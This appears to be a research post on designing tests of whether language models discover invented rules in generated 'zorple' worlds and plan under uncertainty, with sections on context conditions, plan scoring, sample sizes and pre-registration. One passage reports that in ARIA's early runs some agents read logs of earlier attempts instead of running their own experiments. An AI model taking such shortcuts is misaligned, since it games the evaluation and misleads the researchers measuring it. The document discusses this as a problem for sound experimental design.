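*Numberwang* was a pilot for a larger experiment of this kind. In the larger experiment, a program randomly generates a small world of objects, properties, operations and causal rules, and gives them all nonsense names. The example world contains eight "zorples". Each zorple has a number called its "zibblosity" and may or may not be "quizzleplistic". The model can "splorficate" or "wuzzle" a zorple, but nobody tells it what either operation does. The model requests experiments, and a program reports the results. At the end, the model has to show that it has worked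 out the rules, for example by predicting the results of new experiments.

According to *zorple-science* (eggsyntax, 2024), everything is invented so that each world, which is created just before the test and disappears afterwards, can't be in the training data. This rules out recall of a particular world, but the kinds of rule, such as doubling, may still be familiar under new names.

The larger experiment ran from January to April 2025 at AI Safety Camp, a programme of short research projects. The published summary reports that leading models can work out such worlds, "although not yet reliably". It gives no scores, model names or number of worlds. In June 2026, a list of posts by eggsyntax, who led the project, still included no full report. The result is therefore hard to assess. The models tested are also long out of date.

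Other groups have since built similar worlds. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes five virtual worlds with about five hidden rules each. GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two, but neither found more than three in the ecology, physics or genetics worlds. ARIA counted only the best of three runs in each world, which makes unreliable models look better than they are, and didn't penalise wrong rules.

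*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) is the closest existing version of a full test. It uses 56 worlds with invented names, and its checks for admitting a world are worth copying. A program that knew the rules had to reach the goal every time, and random actions could reach it in at most 2 of 2,000 attempts. A reference model then had to succeed in at least 8 of 10 attempts with the rules and at most 2 of 10 without them. Four of the 60 candidate worlds failed these checks.

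The reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, was also one of the six models tested, so using it to choose the worlds helped make its scores low without the rules and high with them. In a new experiment, the worlds should be chosen with a model that isn't being tested.

### Four contexts for the same problem

Suppose one of the generated worlds has these rules:

- Splorficating a zorple doubles its zibblosity.
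- Wuzzling a zorple adds 2 to its zibblosity.
- Glimbing a zorple reveals whether it is quizzleplistic.
- Splorficating a quizzleplistic zorple destroys it.

The model first gets 30 experiments to find out what it can, and the harness saves the record. The learning test then uses new zorples that are not quizzleplistic. One problem is to raise a zorple's zibblosity from 3 to 10. Wuzzling it gives 5, and then splorficating it gives 10. Another is to get from 7 to 16, which takes the same two operations in the opposite order, so a model that only repeats a sequence that worked before will fail.

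The model has to submit all its actions at once, because if it could try actions during the test, it would start learning again, even without a history. The worlds in a real test would also need more operations and longer solutions than this example, since choosing randomly among its three operations finds a two-action answer one time in nine.

Each problem goes to the same model in four separate sessions, which differ only in what the context contains. The scores here are made up:

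| What the model reads before the problem | Score |
|---|---|
| No history | 0.10 |
| The record of its experiments in a different world | 0.15 |
| The record of its experiments in this world | 0.60 |
| The rules of this world | 0.90 |

The model's own history raises its score by 0.50. But a history that contains nothing about this world raises it by 0.05, perhaps because it shows the model the format or reminds it that order can matter. The other 0.45 comes from what the model learned about this world. The score with the rules is another 0.30 higher, and that gap is what the model failed to discover or couldn't extract from its record.

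The different world should use different names. If it used the same names with different rules, its history would mislead the model and exaggerate the advantage of the correct history. The two histories should also be equally long. A simple way to balance them is to use every record twice, once with its own world and once with another.

Giving a fresh session a saved record seems harmless. Liu compared agents that had lived through earlier attempts with new agents that received the complete record, and found no clear loss for any of the three models tested. Repeated summaries, however, can lower scores. On ten worlds chosen because notes had worked badly there, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 4.29 marks out of 5 with the full record, but 1.65 when each agent had only a 300-character note written from the previous note and one new attempt. The test should therefore supply the whole record, or it will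 partly measure note-taking.

Liu ran three of the four conditions. These are average marks out of 5, and the last column is calculated from the others:

| Model | No history | Own history | Rules stated | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 85% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 51% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 26% |

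All four models could use the rules, but they differed greatly in how well they could discover them. This is strong evidence that the best models of late 2026 learn invented rules from experience. Without a different-world history, we can't tell how much of the gain came from practice with the format. GPT-6 Luna gained only 0.88 marks in total, so practice with the format can't have added more than that for this model.

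The wording of the rules needs testing too. Several of Liu's notes contained every rule, but the reference model still failed until Liu reworded them.

### A plan written before the first action

In the planning test, the model reads the rules, so a failure to learn them can't affect the result. The task is to raise a zorple's zibblosity from 4 to 16. Splorficating twice is quickest, but it destroys a quizzleplistic zorple, and there is no replacement. Wuzzling six times always works. The model can also glimb the zorple before choosing. Reaching 16 earns 1 point, minus 0.05 for each action, and destroying the zorple earns nothing.

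The prompt explains a plan format that allows "if". It gives the share of zorples that are quizzleplistic along with the other facts, and doesn't warn that anything might go wrong. The model has to submit its plan before it takes any action. A program then runs the plan from every possible hidden state and calculates

plan score = Σ (probability of the state) × (reward in that state)

Here there are only two states, since a zorple is either ordinary or quizzleplistic:

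| Plan | Reward if ordinary | Reward if quizzleplistic | Score if 10% are ordinary | Score if 70% are ordinary | Score if 98% are ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splorficate twice | 0.90 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.63 | **0.88** |
| Wuzzle six times | 0.70 | 0.70 | **0.70** | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Glimb, then choose | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.67 | **0.79** | 0.85 |

Each plan is best at one of the three levels, so a model that always glimbs will lose points at the other two. At 70%, a model that assumes the zorple is ordinary and relies on replanning later can't undo the mistake, so it does worse than one that wuzzles.

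Running the plan from every state also catches branches that do nothing. Suppose a model writes "glimb, then splorficate twice" and ignores what glimbing reveals. A tester who ran this plan once would have a 70% chance of seeing it succeed. But its score is only about 0.60, which is lower than the score for splorficating without glimbing first.

The same model should also attempt the same problems one action at a time. If it glimbs before splorficating in these attempts but leaves glimbing out of its written plan, it can notice a danger as it gets close but didn't prepare for it at the start.

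### How many worlds

Suppose the experimenters want to detect a gain of 0.1. For each world, they subtract the score with a different world's history from the score with the model's own. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, the number of worlds they need is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.4 ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 126

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no gain. The 0.84 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.1. Halving the gain quadruples the number of worlds needed, so detecting a gain of 0.05 would take about 500 worlds, while detecting a gain of 0.2 would take 32.

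With 20 worlds, the 95% interval extends 2.09 × 0.4 ÷ √20, or about 0.19, either side of the measured gain. The multiplier rises to 2.09 because 20 worlds give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. A measured gain of 0.1 could reflect a true gain of 0.29 or a true loss of 0.09. An experiment this small would detect a true gain of 0.1 less than one time in five.

The sample size should be counted in worlds, not steps. Treating the 1,000 steps (50 in each of 20 worlds) as independent would shrink the interval to about 0.025 either way, which is too narrow because the steps depend on each other, as in the Pokémon runs. A model that misses the doubling rule early on will keep failing for the same reason. The claim is also about how the model handles new worlds, and the experiment has sampled only 20. Similarly, repeated attempts in Zhang's three physics worlds are informative about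 those worlds but provide little evidence about invented physics in general.

Adding worlds helps more than repeating runs in the same worlds. A standard deviation of 0.4 corresponds to a variance of 0.16. Suppose 0.09 of this comes from differences between worlds and 0.07 from luck in a single run. Running each world five times cuts the variance from luck to 0.014, which reduces the number of worlds needed from 126 to 82 but raises the number of runs per condition from 126 to 410.

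The standard deviation of 0.4 is an assumption, and a small pilot should check it. Based on Liu's results, it may be too high. Liu compared agents that kept their whole history with agents that inherited short notes. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the average difference over the 56 worlds was 0.64 marks (95% interval 0.31 to 0.96). This implies a standard deviation of about 1.2 marks, or 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, in which case 50 worlds would be enough. But Liu averaged several attempts in each world, which reduces the variation due to chance.

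Worlds count as separate observations only if no information passes between them. In ARIA's early runs, some agents looked through the logs of previous attempts instead of running their own experiments. Each session therefore needs its own isolated folder.

### What to fix in advance

Experimenters who see the results first can choose a scoring rule that favours their view. To prevent this, Zhang wrote the predictions, exact prompts, pass criteria and scoring scripts into a file before collecting any data, then calculated the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents that changes if even one character does. An automatic check compared the file with its recorded hash whenever someone updated the project. If a criterion proved flawed, the rule was to publish a new version, flag the change and keep the old file.

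A hash shows that a file hasn't changed, but not when somebody wrote it. The experimenters should therefore post the hash somewhere that records the date independently.

Prompts need the same care. *Numberwang*'s experimenters also registered their pilot in advance, but they had already spent about seven hours refining the prompt, largely with Claude 3.6 Sonnet. That model then came first, although it found one rule fewer in each of two reruns. The experimenters acknowledge that the prompt may have favored that model. A fairer procedure would spend equal time refining prompts with each model, using practice worlds that don't appear in the test.

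The file should also name one main comparison, here between the model's own history and one from a different world, and state which worlds count. Letting the note-writer read the full record added 0.39 marks over all 56 worlds but 1.82 on the ten where GPT-6.1 Sol lost most by relying on notes, so reporting only the larger figure would greatly overstate the benefit. The file also needs a rule for unreadable answers, such as one retry and then a score of zero.

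Finally, the experimenters need a rule for when to stop, and the simplest is to run all 126 worlds and analyse them once. If they instead test for significance after every 25 worlds and stop as soon as they find it, five tests raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%.

### Reading the results

*Numberwang* asked readers to predict the outcome of the larger experiment and to say whether a surprise would change their minds. The answers would be more useful if they included probabilities. Suppose someone who thinks model abilities are real and growing gives a result a 60% chance, and someone who holds the retrieval view gives it 10%. If the result occurs, an undecided reader who started at 50–50 should now give the first view an 86% chance. If both had given the result 60%, the reader should not move at all, even if the result looks impressive.

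These are five possible patterns, with made-up scores:

| Result | No history | Different world | Own history | Rules stated | Written plans | View it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the rules and plans by the odds | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.90 | Glimb only when it pays | Real and growing abilities |
| Uses rules but can't find them | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.90 | The same at all odds | Mostly retrieval |
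| Does well only with help | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.90 | Good only with calculated averages | Outside structure needed |
| Gains equally from any history | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | Mixed | None |
| Fails even with the rules | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Poor | None |

A defender of the retrieval view could attribute a high score for learning and planning to training. Once the world generator is public, a company can train a model on thousands of its worlds, and Kambhampati's group would call the result reasoning compiled into retrieval. To test this explanation, the experimenters can keep some kinds of rule out of the public version, such as rules that depend on what happened three actions earlier. If the retrieval view is right, the gain should disappear in worlds with those rules. That result would support the view, and an equally large gain would count seriously against it.

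A model that can use rules it is given but can't work them out itself may have run bad experiments. To check, the experimenters could give it a record of experiments run by a program that tests each operation systematically. If its score rises from 0.20 to 0.80, it can learn from good evidence but doesn't collect it, which is a narrower failing than the retrieval view describes.

Testing whether outside structure helps requires an extra run on the same worlds, because the four contexts don't test it. In that run, the harness could make the model write its rules as a program and test them against the record, as Schema does. It could also calculate the average score of each plan the model proposes. If the learning score rises from 0.30 to 0.80 and the plans also improve, the structure supplied something the model lacked. If a newer model scores 0.80 without the structure, models needed it only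 temporarily.

If all histories help equally, the model may have learned the format or a general lesson about experimenting, and this design can't separate the two. If a model fails even when given the rules, the cause could be arithmetic, the plan format or badly worded rules, so its low score with its own history isn't evidence that it can't learn. A score of 0.85 without any history is just as uninformative, because the model has almost nothing left to learn.

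The results could also be mixed. A model might learn the rules from its own history but then write a plan that splorficates a zorple with a 30% chance of destroying it. That would support the second view on learning but count against it on planning. Liu's results already make it likely that the strongest models would learn the rules.
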